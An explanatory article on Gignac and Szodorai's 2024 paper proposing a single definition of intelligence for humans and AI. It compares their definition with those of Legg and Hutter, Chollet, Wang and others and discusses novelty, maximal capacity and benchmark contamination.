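# Gignac and Szodorai's "Defining intelligence" (2024): one definition for humans and AI

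## The paper and its definitions of human and artificial intelligence

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, and computer scientists have been trying to build artificial intelligence for about seventy years, but neither field has agreed on a definition. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts on human intelligence in 1986, they received two dozen different definitions. Reviews of the computing literature have found a similar variety. Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024) proposes a single definition for both fields, in which intelligence is the maximum ability of a person or machine to achieve a goal that is new to it.

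Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai are psychologists at the University of Western Australia and Curtin University, respectively, both in Australia. The journal *Intelligence* published their paper online on 8 April 2024, as article 101832 in volume 104. Gignac conceived and wrote it, and the contribution statement credits Szodorai with the investigation. The paper is conceptual and reports no new data. Its evidence comes from other people's studies of human test-takers and AI systems.

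Gignac and Szodorai complain that psychology and computer science use the same words for different things. Psychologists, for example, use "general intelligence" for a pattern in the test scores of many people, while computer scientists mostly use it for a level of ability, roughly the human one. Da Silveira and Lopes (2023) had already argued in *Intelligence across humans and machines* that the lack of a standard definition was keeping psychology and computing from learning from each other. Gignac and Szodorai take their solution from psychological testing, and explaining it requires some of that field's vocabulary.

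### Some terms from psychological testing

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour or test performance. Anxiety and self-esteem are constructs, and Gignac and Szodorai put energy, in physics, in the same class. A standardized test uses the same instructions and procedure for everybody. Reliability is the consistency of the scores. A test is valid if one can justifiably read its scores as a sign of the attribute it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a test could rank people in the same order every week and be measuring how much they had practised.

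The paper classifies human abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which arranges them in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow skills such as induction and spatial relations. The middle level contains broad abilities, 17 of them in the 2018 review that the paper follows. These include fluid reasoning, which depends very little on prior knowledge, and comprehension-knowledge, which covers things like vocabulary. The top level is the general factor, g, which statistically represents what scores on diverse ability tests have in common. Pothos and Widdows (2025) explain in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that a hierarchy of this kind is one way to reconcile Charles Spearman's 1904 theory of a general factor with Louis Thurstone's 1938 theory of seven primary abilities.

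### The definition of human intelligence

The paper's abstract definition of human intelligence, which doesn't specify how to measure it, is a human's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]." The wording comes from Gignac (2018), *Conceptualizing and Measuring Intelligence*, a chapter in a SAGE handbook on personality and individual differences. The 2024 paper supplied only the bracketed word.

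"Maximal capacity" separates what a person can do from what the person usually does. Some people do very well on formal tests but seldom use that ability in daily life, because they lack the motivation or don't much enjoy thinking hard. As evidence, Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement, a trait that covers how readily people seek out mental effort. The two measures therefore share about a fifth of their variance (0.45 squared), so they are plainly different things. Which of them to call "intelligence" is a matter of convention, and choosing maximal capacity is reasonable for a field whose tests are meant to measure people's best performance.

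For Gignac and Szodorai, a goal is novel when it poses a problem that the person has not encountered before. Most of their later argument about AI, which concerns how much of a test was already in the machine's training data, depends on this requirement. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) describe a problem as a goal that is not immediately attainable. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a problem exists when a living creature has a goal and does not know how to reach it. In a matrix reasoning test, for example, the examiner explains at the start that the goal is to find the missing figure in each sequence. That goal stays the same throughout, and only the rule behind each pattern is new. "Novel goal" is therefore best read as a goal that the person has no ready method for reaching, though the paper never puts it that way.

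The paper does not discuss the word "successfully", which is redundant because achieving a goal already means succeeding. The word matters only when someone has to mark the answers.

The last part of the definition gives the mechanism, perceptual-cognitive processes, which include attention, vision, hearing and the integration of the senses. Gignac and Szodorai reason that people have to select and take in relevant information before they can use it intelligently, so even memory span depends on sensory processing. The clause also excludes other means of achieving a goal. A climber who gets over an unfamiliar wall by arm strength alone has achieved a novel goal, but that strength is not part of the climber's intelligence.

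### From definition to test

A psychologist can't tell from an abstract definition what test to build. Gignac and Szodorai quote the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys, who held that scientists have a duty to define concepts in ways that fit their measurements. They add an operational definition, which defines intelligence by the test performance that would measure it. Under this definition, intelligence is a person's "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring", again using perceptual-cognitive processes.

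This definition replaces the goal with a task, which must be novel in a strict sense. The test-taker should have had no exposure to the task and ideally should not know what type of question to expect, because anyone who knows can prepare. The task must be standardized because psychologists test people to compare them, and the comparison is fair only if everyone had the same opportunity to perform. Veridical scoring means marking responses against objective, widely accepted answers. The paper's example is a multiple-choice vocabulary question on the meaning of "ambiguous", for which language experts have agreed on the correct option beforehand.

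That example doesn't fit well with the requirement that tasks be novel, since test-takers either already know what "ambiguous" means or they don't. Kovacs and Conway (2019) define fluid reasoning as the ability to solve problems in novel situations where a person can't rely on skills or knowledge already acquired. If "novel" is read that strictly, intelligence would include only this one of the CHC model's seventeen abilities, which Gignac and Szodorai clearly don't want. One of their footnotes suggests a looser reading. They would rather call the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Achievement an IQ test, because it contains material for which people may have had no specific training. On this reading, a task can draw on knowledge people pick up over a lifetime, as long as they haven't prepared specifically for it. This standard is workable for people but much harder to apply to a language model,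 whose training text includes a large share of everything people have written, with no clear line between general reading and preparation.

Veridical scoring also leaves out work that has no answer key. A poem or a piece of moral advice may show a great deal of intelligence, but the operational definition can't measure it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports a related criticism of definitions that rest on complex problem solving: the more complex a problem, the less likely it is to have a single correct answer. Chen adds that comparing two very capable systems may need problems whose answers humans don't know. Such problems can't be scored in Gignac and Szodorai's sense unless people or a mechanical check can confirm the answers.

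### The same words for machines

For artificial intelligence the paper keeps the human wording and makes two substitutions: "artificial system" for "human", and "computational algorithms" for "perceptual-cognitive processes".

| Definition | Whose maximal capacity | To do what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, abstract | a human's | achieve a novel goal successfully | perceptual-cognitive processes |
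| Artificial, abstract | an artificial system's | achieve a novel goal successfully | computational algorithms |
| Human, operational | a person's | complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring | perceptual-cognitive processes |
| Artificial, operational | an artificial system's | complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring | computational algorithms |

The second substitution follows from Gignac and Szodorai's view that artificial intelligence is not a psychological construct, since it does not originate in human cognitive or emotional processes. They call it a computational construct, which researchers infer from the outcomes that data processing and machine learning produce when they simulate aspects of human thought and decision-making. Natural selection shaped human intelligence, whereas engineers built artificial intelligence on purpose. Both are still constructs,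 which is enough to justify pairing them. Researchers cannot observe intelligence directly in a model or a person, so both fields need clear definitions and sound measurement.

In a footnote, Gignac and Szodorai write that a goal in AI is a target state that human programmers set and that the system does not generate for itself. A chess program pursues a win because its makers programmed that objective, and it has no desire to win. This description fits a chess program better than a current chatbot or agent, which is given its goal by a user in ordinary language and may then work out intermediate goals on its own. But the definition of intelligence doesn't depend on who sets the goal, and people who take an IQ test don't choose theirs either.

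### Whether the mechanism clause excludes anything

The clause about algorithms is much weaker than its human counterpart. Gignac and Szodorai define a computational algorithm as any set of rules or procedures that a computer uses to solve a problem or accomplish a task, from simple hand-written instructions to deep learning. Everything a computer does fits that description, so as a test of intelligence the clause excludes almost nothing, except perhaps what a robot achieves because of its motors. The clause also doesn't require perception. Pothos and Widdows attribute the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of embodiment and apparent lack of awareness, but the definition requires neither, and a system that only reads and writes text can qualify.

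The clause does separate human and artificial intelligence by definition. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) argues instead for a black-box definition, based on what an intelligent system does and not how it does it. Chen's paper offers a useful test, which is whether the words in a definition mean the same thing for humans and for AI. Chen argues that "memory" fails this test because we can say that a computer's memory is full or that it needs more, but we can't say this of a person in the same sense.

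Chen doesn't apply this check to Gignac and Szodorai's definitions, and the result would be mixed. "Standardized" and "veridical" apply to both people and machines. The mechanism clause, however, names a different thing for each, so a person and a machine with identical scores on the same test have, strictly speaking, shown two different constructs. Anyone who mainly wants to rank people against machines would do better to drop the clause. But there is good reason to keep it, because equal scores may have quite different causes, and including the mechanism avoids hiding this.

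### What a machine's maximum is

Maximal capacity is a fairly clear idea for a person taking an exam, but a language model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can call and the computing time its operator will pay for. Gignac and Szodorai don't say which of these settings shows the model's maximum.

An episode from late 2024 shows how much can depend on it. ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that the winner of that year's competition solved 53.5% of the puzzles under a cap on computing. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of a different set, which the organisers had meant to be of similar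 difficulty. o3 had no cap, and its computing cost an estimated $346,000.

These were different systems, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of money alone. But the case still shows a difficulty with the word "maximal". If it means the best result under any conditions, o3's capacity is whatever it could achieve with a still larger budget, and so depends on the budget as much as on the model. Pfister and Jud include efficiency in their own definition, under which an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, with less knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai's definition has no term for efficiency, so it counts a success the same however much it cost.

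Their operational definition partly solves this problem. People who test humans set a procedure, which may include a time limit and a ban on calculators, and ask for the best performance within it, not the best under all conceivable conditions. Testers of machines could fix the prompt, the tools and the computing budget in the same way. Gignac and Szodorai come close to proposing this when they call for uniform protocols. They complain that developers run the same AI test in different environments and with different parameters, which can alter the results significantly. But uniformity can conflict with the requirement that performance be "maximal". A prompt that brings out the best in one model may not do so in another, and a tester who adjusts the prompt for each model gives up part of the standardization.

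Tools also make it hard to say where a system ends. *On the universal definition of intelligence* describes a thought experiment in which an ordinary person sits inside a robot of superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person in the robot will outdo the same person without it on any problem, yet most of us would say the two are about equally intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai's human definition gives the right result here, since motors are not perceptual-cognitive processes. Their definition of AI does not similarly exclude a language model's calculator or search engine, because those run on algorithms too. They count integrated systems that combine several types of AI as AI systems, so the natural reading is that the bare model is one system and the model with its tools is another, each with its own capacity. Anyone reporting a test result would then have to specify which system took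 the test.

Defining intelligence as a "maximal capacity" implies that a failure is weaker evidence than a success, for both people and machines. Barring luck, a single success on a truly novel task shows that the capacity was there. But a bored test-taker can score below their ability, and a model can fail with one prompt and succeed with the next, so a single failure shows little.

### How other writers have used the definitions

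Most later uses of the paper are passing citations. PS-Wiki's *Intelligence*, a reference page, reproduces all four definitions beside others from a book and a website, without comment. In *ChatGPT on Intelligence*, Walker (2026) posted a machine-written summary of the paper as course material. In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston cites the paper only to support the point that researchers lack a clear concept of intelligence. Johnston then tries out a concept that, unlike the paper's, includes neither novelty nor maximal capacity: a capacity to carry out functions or activities flexibly and adaptively through interaction with an environment.

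Chen also looks for a definition that covers both humans and AI. Chen lists Gignac and Szodorai in the bibliography, but does not include their definition among the six examined at length. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a follow-up study that Gignac co-wrote, on whether the abilities of large language models correlate with one another. That question is more about the structure of test scores than about the definitions. No journal appears to have published a rebuttal or other commentary devoted to the definitions themselves.

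## Earlier definitions and the authors' reasons for rejecting them

Sternberg and Detterman's two dozen definitions are only a fraction of those in print. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They think many of these express the same idea in different words: an agent with goals in some environment is more intelligent the better it adapts to different goals and environments. Gignac and Szodorai also see agreement on the core ideas, but they dislike the form of the best-known definitions.

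### Lists of abilities

Gignac and Szodorai's main example of an earlier definition is a 1997 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which 52 professors signed. As they quote it, intelligence is an ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, learn fast and learn from experience. They object that this is a list of examples. Psychologists recognise far more abilities than these seven, and the list supplies no concept that covers them all. They argue that a good definition must be abstract enough to cover all these abilities and detailed enough to show what doesn't count as intelligence.

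But their quotation leaves out the beginning of the sentence. Legg and Hutter quote the full sentence, which defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability that, among other things, involves" the seven abilities. So the signatories did name a concept, and they acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The concept is thin, though, since it excludes little beyond narrow skills.

Gignac and Szodorai make the same complaint about the definition given by David Wechsler, a psychologist who developed some of the most widely used intelligence tests. In the 1940s Wechsler defined intelligence as a person's "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. The complaint fits this definition badly, because dealing effectively with one's environment is too broad a criterion, not one narrow ability among many. A rich person, for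 example, can do it by paying other people.

Other psychologists had avoided lists long before. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence in 1937 as an organism's ability "to solve new problems", and James Drever's 1952 dictionary of psychology included the capacity to meet novel situations. Gignac and Szodorai revive this novelty requirement and extend it to machines.

When the subject is AI, a better reason to avoid lists is that a list of human abilities could miss whatever a machine relies on. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), treats intelligence as the effect of abilities like those in Gottfredson's statement. Other abilities, including some that people lack, might produce the same effect.

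### Tasks that require human intelligence

The most common definition of AI is the ability of machines to do tasks that typically require human intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai call it circular and unspecific because it leaves human intelligence undefined. They add that it describes a goal of AI rather than defining AI.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks. Explaining artificial intelligence through human intelligence is circular only if one then explains human intelligence through artificial intelligence. Anyone with a separate account of human intelligence avoids this, and Gignac and Szodorai have one. Their remark about goals is more accurate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1968 version by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who was describing AI as a science. Describing a science by its goal makes sense, but it doesn't identify an attribute that one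 machine might have more of than another.

The definition would fail even if this gap were filled, as Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to acquire skills. A program can play equally well without that ability, because its engineers can design a search procedure that works only for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it was useful beyond similar board games. Whether a task "requires intelligence" therefore depends on how the person or program doing it gained the ability to do it.

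Chollet contrasts Minsky's definition with José Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of one by John McCarthy, another founder of the field. In this paraphrase, AI is about getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Such tasks are very close to what Gignac and Szodorai mean by a novel goal.

### Goals in a wide range of environments

Gignac and Szodorai look more closely at four definitions of AI that have some connection with psychology. The closest to their own is Legg and Hutter's, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They object that it doesn't require the goals to be novel, and consider "novel goals" more precise than a wide range of environments. They also object that it doesn't mention maximal capacity or the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

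Whether novelty is really missing depends on the formula that Legg and Hutter developed from this sentence. In it, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. But nobody tells the agent whether they are fair, and a good agent will change its guess if the results suggest a strong bias.

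The agent's intelligence, written $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of its expected rewards in all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
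- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

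The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. IQ tests also reward this preference. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Novelty is largely built into this measure. The agent starts in each environment with no history and has to discover what brings rewards. There are infinitely many environments, so a designer can't prepare it for each one. Deep Blue would score very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They also write that intelligence is not the ability to deal with a fully known environment.

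Still, the formula counts an agent's rewards regardless of how the agent earned them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent in conversation but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter respond that if such a machine scored highly, they wouldn't care that its answers were precomputed. Gignac and Szodorai are therefore right that this definition doesn't strictly require novelty. The lack of this requirement matters most for a system whose makers have prepared it for a very large number of tasks.

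Gignac and Szodorai's other objections are less persuasive. The rule $\pi$ fixes what the agent does in every situation, so its best performance is the same as its usual one. Legg and Hutter add that an ability an agent never used would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. A psychologist testing a bored student has more reason to distinguish best from usual performance. Legg and Hutter left out the mechanism on purpose, because they care only about how well a system works.

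Achieving "novel goals" also differs from succeeding in "a wide range of environments". A program that solved new problems of a single kind would achieve novel goals, and Gignac and Szodorai's definition doesn't require breadth. Breadth on Legg and Hutter's scale has drawbacks, however. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so testers can only approximate the score. Legg and Hutter also admit they don't know whether a person would outscore some machine-learning algorithms.

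Chollet objects to measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked to find the longest route. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks, which for now should be those that matter to humans.

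Gignac and Szodorai summarise AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2010 definition of intelligence as the ability to recognise patterns while achieving complex goals in complex environments. They like that it mentions patterns, which matches psychologists' accounts of fluid reasoning, but object that it doesn't separate novel goals from familiar ones.

Goertzel (2010) words the definition differently in the abstract of the paper they cite, *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. There he measures an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments relative to "prior distributions" over both, which are weights for the different goals and environments. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. Goertzel aims to model humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialisation.

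The objection about novelty also applies to this version. The weights can favour goals that matter in practice, but those goals can still be entirely familiar. Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general a system is, to separate general AI from narrow AI. It would classify a chess program as narrow, but not a system that its developers had trained on a thousand different tasks.

Complexity doesn't guarantee the missing novelty, or even difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect strategy. Goertzel also wrote in a 2002 mailing-list message that a definition based on complex goals is hard to relate to an IQ test.

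### Adaptation

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence in *Intelligence: From Definition to Design* (2022) as an information-processing system's ability "to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". Gignac and Szodorai, who quote this definition, approve of the phrase "insufficient knowledge", which suggests that nobody trained the system on the problem. But they reject adaptation as a defining feature, and with it a long tradition in psychology, from Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, to Sternberg.

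Gignac and Szodorai reject defining intelligence as adaptation for two reasons. First, adaptation is too broad. Human skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, which involves no thought, and birds adapt to the seasons by migrating, which is partly instinct. Second, it can be unclear whether an adaptation is successful. Psychologists generally regard confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as adaptive, yet it often leads to poor decisions.

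These are good arguments against defining intelligence simply as adaptation, but they don't work against Wang, who uses "adaptation" more narrowly. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, defines intelligence as the "experience-driven form of adaptation" in an information system. It contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem. Tanning is one such fixed response. The book also separates intelligence, in which an individual changes through experience, from evolution, in which a species changes in ways that don't depend on experience. This excludes the instinctive part of migration but would include whatever a bird learns about its route, which probably should count.

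Confirmation bias is not a counterexample to Wang's definition either. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an intelligent system tries to adapt but may fail, because it can rely only on past experience. Wang considers a system adaptive if it would achieve its goals in a future consistent with that experience. A system can therefore meet the definition even when a habit supported by its experience leads to a bad decision.

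Wang disagrees with Gignac and Szodorai about whether systems that solve new problems without changing are intelligent. If a program solved every unfamiliar puzzle at the first attempt but never changed how it worked in response to what it encountered, Gignac and Szodorai's definition would count it as intelligent, but Wang's would not. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), who are broadly sympathetic to Wang, suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition.

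Wang insists on change because a computer's ability at one moment usually doesn't show whether it learned that ability or had it built in. This is easier to tell with people, because babies start with similar abilities, so what a child can do at a given age shows how fast the child has learned. The original IQ score measured this by comparing children with others of different ages, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. For machines, *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes looking at how ability grows over time. An instinctive system would produce a flat line, even if its ability was high, while a learning system would produce a rising one. Gignac and Szodorai share the worry about built-in ability, but they propose testing machines on unfamiliar tasks.

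Legg and Hutter criticise a different part of the definition, the inclusion of limited resources, which they think is either superfluous or wrong. If every system has such limits, there is no need to mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. But Wang's conditions only require a system to be finite, open to new information and working in real time, so even a very powerful computer could meet them.

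Some researchers still argue for adaptation. Xu (2024) calls adaptation or learning an indispensable property of intelligence in *What is Meant by AGI?*, a paper from Wang's department that appeared in the same month as Gignac and Szodorai's.

### Learning

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far it has to generalise beyond that experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this makes learning the core of intelligence, when it is only one ability among many. The CHC model includes it as "learning efficiency", one of seventeen broad abilities. They also argue that generalisation isn't always easy to identify, and that requiring novel tasks is more precise.

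As evidence that intelligence includes more than learning, Gignac and Szodorai cite studies of inspection time. A psychologist briefly shows someone two lines and asks which is longer, to find the shortest exposure at which the person can reliably tell, which is about 45 milliseconds for a typical healthy adult. The task requires almost no prior knowledge and no learning, yet people with shorter inspection times tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about −0.5. This supports the claim that a full account of human intelligence has to include speed, but it doesn't show that speed is separate from the capacity to acquire skills, since quick perception may help a person learn efficiently.

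The CHC model's "learning efficiency" is also much narrower than Chollet's "skill acquisition". It concerns the time and effort a person needs to store new information in long-term memory. In one test, people see faces with names and later have to recall the names. In another, they retell a short story immediately and again after 40 minutes. Chollet uses "skill acquisition" to mean producing a method that works on new cases, such as a program that can play unseen levels of a video game. Chollet writes that the definition covers memory and fluid intelligence, and links the widest form of generalisation to the general factor at the top of the CHC model. The objection that learning is just one of seventeen abilities therefore conflates two meanings of "learning".

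Some of Gignac and Szodorai's own evidence supports Chollet's definition. They report that more intelligent people benefit more from training, and that prior knowledge makes new tasks easier to learn. They take this to mean that learning depends on many other abilities. If so, how efficiently someone acquires skills reflects all those abilities. Chollet's formula already corrects for prior knowledge.

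Learning may have a small place in models of human intelligence partly because it's hard to test. Gignac and Szodorai point out that a psychologist has at most about 90 minutes for a comprehensive test, which is too little to measure learning in any depth. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that standard tests measure what people know and can solve at the time of the test. Someone who learns quickly but has had little schooling may therefore score badly.

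Researchers disagree about how to treat acquired knowledge. The CHC model includes vocabulary, reading and writing among human abilities. Chollet regards such abilities as products of intelligence that are hard to distinguish from skills, and would leave them out of tests of general AI. Gignac and Szodorai cannot easily do the same, because human intelligence tests include vocabulary and they want one framework for both human and artificial intelligence.

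### Novelty as a matter of degree

Chollet's formula also treats novelty differently. In simplified form, it averages this quantity over the chosen tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more:

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The last three terms are measured against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. "Priors" is the share of that program's information that the system has before training. "Experience" is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. "Generalization difficulty" is the share still missing when the system's starting state is combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that training program already works in the test.

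Suppose the shortest good solution to a task contains 100 bits of information. System A starts with 20 of them and gets 30 from training, so it has to work out the other 50. System B starts with 60 and gets 30 from training, so it has to work out only 10. If both reach the same skill, the rest of the formula gives A a value of 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and B a value of 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. B's success counts a ninth as much as A's because B already had most of the information it needed.

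Gignac and Szodorai treat novelty as a condition that a task either meets or doesn't. This is simpler than Chollet's approach and suits an IQ test whose questions the publisher keeps secret, but it works less well for a language model, which can have had more or less exposure to a question. Chollet's approach can represent those degrees of exposure.

Chollet also considers who a task must be novel to. An engineer can work out how to solve one type of IQ question and write the method into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, which solved geometric analogies. Each new question would be novel to the program, but the engineer would have done the thinking. Chollet therefore wants tests that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Gignac and Szodorai don't mention developers in their definition, but they too are reluctant to credit a machine with a strategy that its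 programmers supplied.

But nobody can calculate Chollet's quantities exactly for a real system. They depend on the length of the shortest possible program, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, and on a full record of what the system started with and learned in training. As a practical substitute, Chollet created the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which are meant to rely only on basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects don't just stop existing.

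## Why the authors saw achievement rather than intelligence in AI

In early 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence. This judgement depends on their requirement that goals be novel, which they explain with a saying often credited to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do. A student who has revised for an exam already knows what to do, so a good score is weaker evidence of intelligence. The same applies to a program whose developers trained it on the exam.

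### Achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai describe intelligence as a broad potential to do well in many domains. Achievement is the result of developing that potential in one domain through teaching or practice. Achievement tests measure what people have deliberately learned. Examples include the American bar exam and the PISA tests of 15-year-olds' reading, maths and science. Expertise is the mastery of a large, structured body of knowledge through long practice, which leads to exceptionally high performance. Gignac and Szodorai call the machine equivalents "artificial achievement" and "artificial expertise".

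In people, intelligence and achievement overlap. Scores on the two kinds of test share a good deal of variance, though less than half, and a footnote in the paper allows that schooling may raise intelligence itself to some degree. Gignac and Szodorai still keep the two apart, partly because intelligence predicts more about a person's life than any single achievement does. Their other reason is that developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests they will take. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

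1. A test score is evidence of intelligence only if the task was new to the person or machine taking the test.
2. A task is no longer new to someone who has studied its content, practised similar items or received a strategy for solving it.
3. Developers usually prepare AI systems for their tests in at least one of these ways.
4. AI test scores are therefore usually evidence of achievement or expertise, not of intelligence.

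This conclusion is only about evidence. A model that practised for a test might have done just as well without practice, and we can't tell from its score. Gignac and Szodorai mostly respect this limit, calling it "debatable" whether the successes of AI signify intelligence. But in their closing paragraph they write that systems with artificial achievement or expertise don't reach the threshold of artificial intelligence, which doesn't follow.

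### What practice does to human scores

The clearest human evidence comes from memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after seeing or hearing them once. After about 250 hours of practice, two college students, DD and SF, could repeat 68 and 82 digits respectively. DD practised for another 350 hours and reached 106.

Such gains hardly transferred to other tasks. In a 2019 study that Gignac and Szodorai cite, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters, and those who trained on digits they saw didn't even improve on digits they heard. SF's span of 82 was therefore a poor measure of SF's general memory, although an ordinary person's digit span is a reasonable one.

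Gignac and Szodorai also cite research on the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 matrix puzzles that is one of the best tests of fluid reasoning. When people took the test three times, about 45 days apart, they solved about two more puzzles on each retest. Later researchers attributed the gains to familiarity with the format and, in an eye-tracking study, to better test-taking strategies. They found no sign that repeated testing had taught people the rules or made them better at reasoning.

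Two puzzles out of 36 is a small gain, though. Someone who goes from 22 to 24 still solved most of the puzzles by reasoning, so a second sitting makes the test a slightly worse measure of intelligence but doesn't turn it into a measure of achievement. Hundreds of hours of practice on one task distort the score much more. The human studies show that preparation can raise a score without raising the underlying ability, but finding out how far this has happened with an AI system requires looking at how its developers prepared it.

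### How developers prepared their systems

The argument is strongest for programs built to solve matrix puzzles. Gignac and Szodorai cite a 2022 review by Mikołaj Małkiński and Jacek Mańdziuk, who reported that developers train these programs specifically on matrix puzzles. The reviewers considered the 60 puzzles in a simpler version of the test too few to train a system on, whereas a person is supposed to take the same test without practice.

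With large language models, the problem is usually accidental. Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes material from a test, which may be the questions or even the answers. Gignac and Szodorai note that developers can reduce leakage but can rarely rule it out. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on an old public test. But they don't estimate how much leakage raised any particular model's score, so their point doesn't show that leakage explains all of a model's success.

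Their third example is a 2004 program, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which can solve the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of blocks from one peg to another without placing a larger block on a smaller one. Psychologists don't tell test-takers how to plan their moves, because working out intermediate goals is much of what the puzzle measures. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the program's designers had built in methods for approaching and organising the problem, so the designers had done part of the thinking. The objection is sound for a system with hand-written strategies, but it hardly applies to a language model, which learns its strategies from data.

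The paper's other evidence is weaker. Gignac and Szodorai mention "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide a task among several neural networks, as systems that people recognise as showing expertise. But "expert" is an engineering term for one part of the model, whatever its level of skill. They also point out that some language models could write coherent stories but did badly at understanding what a speaker implies without saying (implicature). They take this unevenness as a sign that the skills were trained separately.

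Gignac and Szodorai acknowledge exceptions. A 2014 system learned to classify and produce new Japanese speech sounds from single examples. A 2024 system learned from recordings of one child's everyday experience to link words with objects, and could then recognise new images of those objects. They suggest that models which learn language this way, without extensive training on text, may bring artificial intelligence closer.

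### How new a task has to be

A question can be new even when its type is familiar, as when someone who has done a hundred matrix puzzles is given another they haven't seen. Gignac and Szodorai would ideally like the type of question to be unfamiliar too. Almost every AI system fails to meet that condition, because its training data include descriptions of most kinds of test.

But Gignac and Szodorai accept vocabulary tests, which implies a looser standard for people that rules out only specific preparation. If the same standard applies to machines, a matrix score still doesn't count when the system has trained on matrix puzzles or seen the test items. Broad training on books and websites doesn't disqualify the score, just as a general education doesn't disqualify a person's.

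"Defining intelligence" also treats expertise and intelligence as competing explanations of a score, when both can be true. "Expertise" describes how someone came to perform so well, and "intelligence", in the paper's sense, describes success at something new. An experienced engineer who repairs a fault nobody has seen before shows both.

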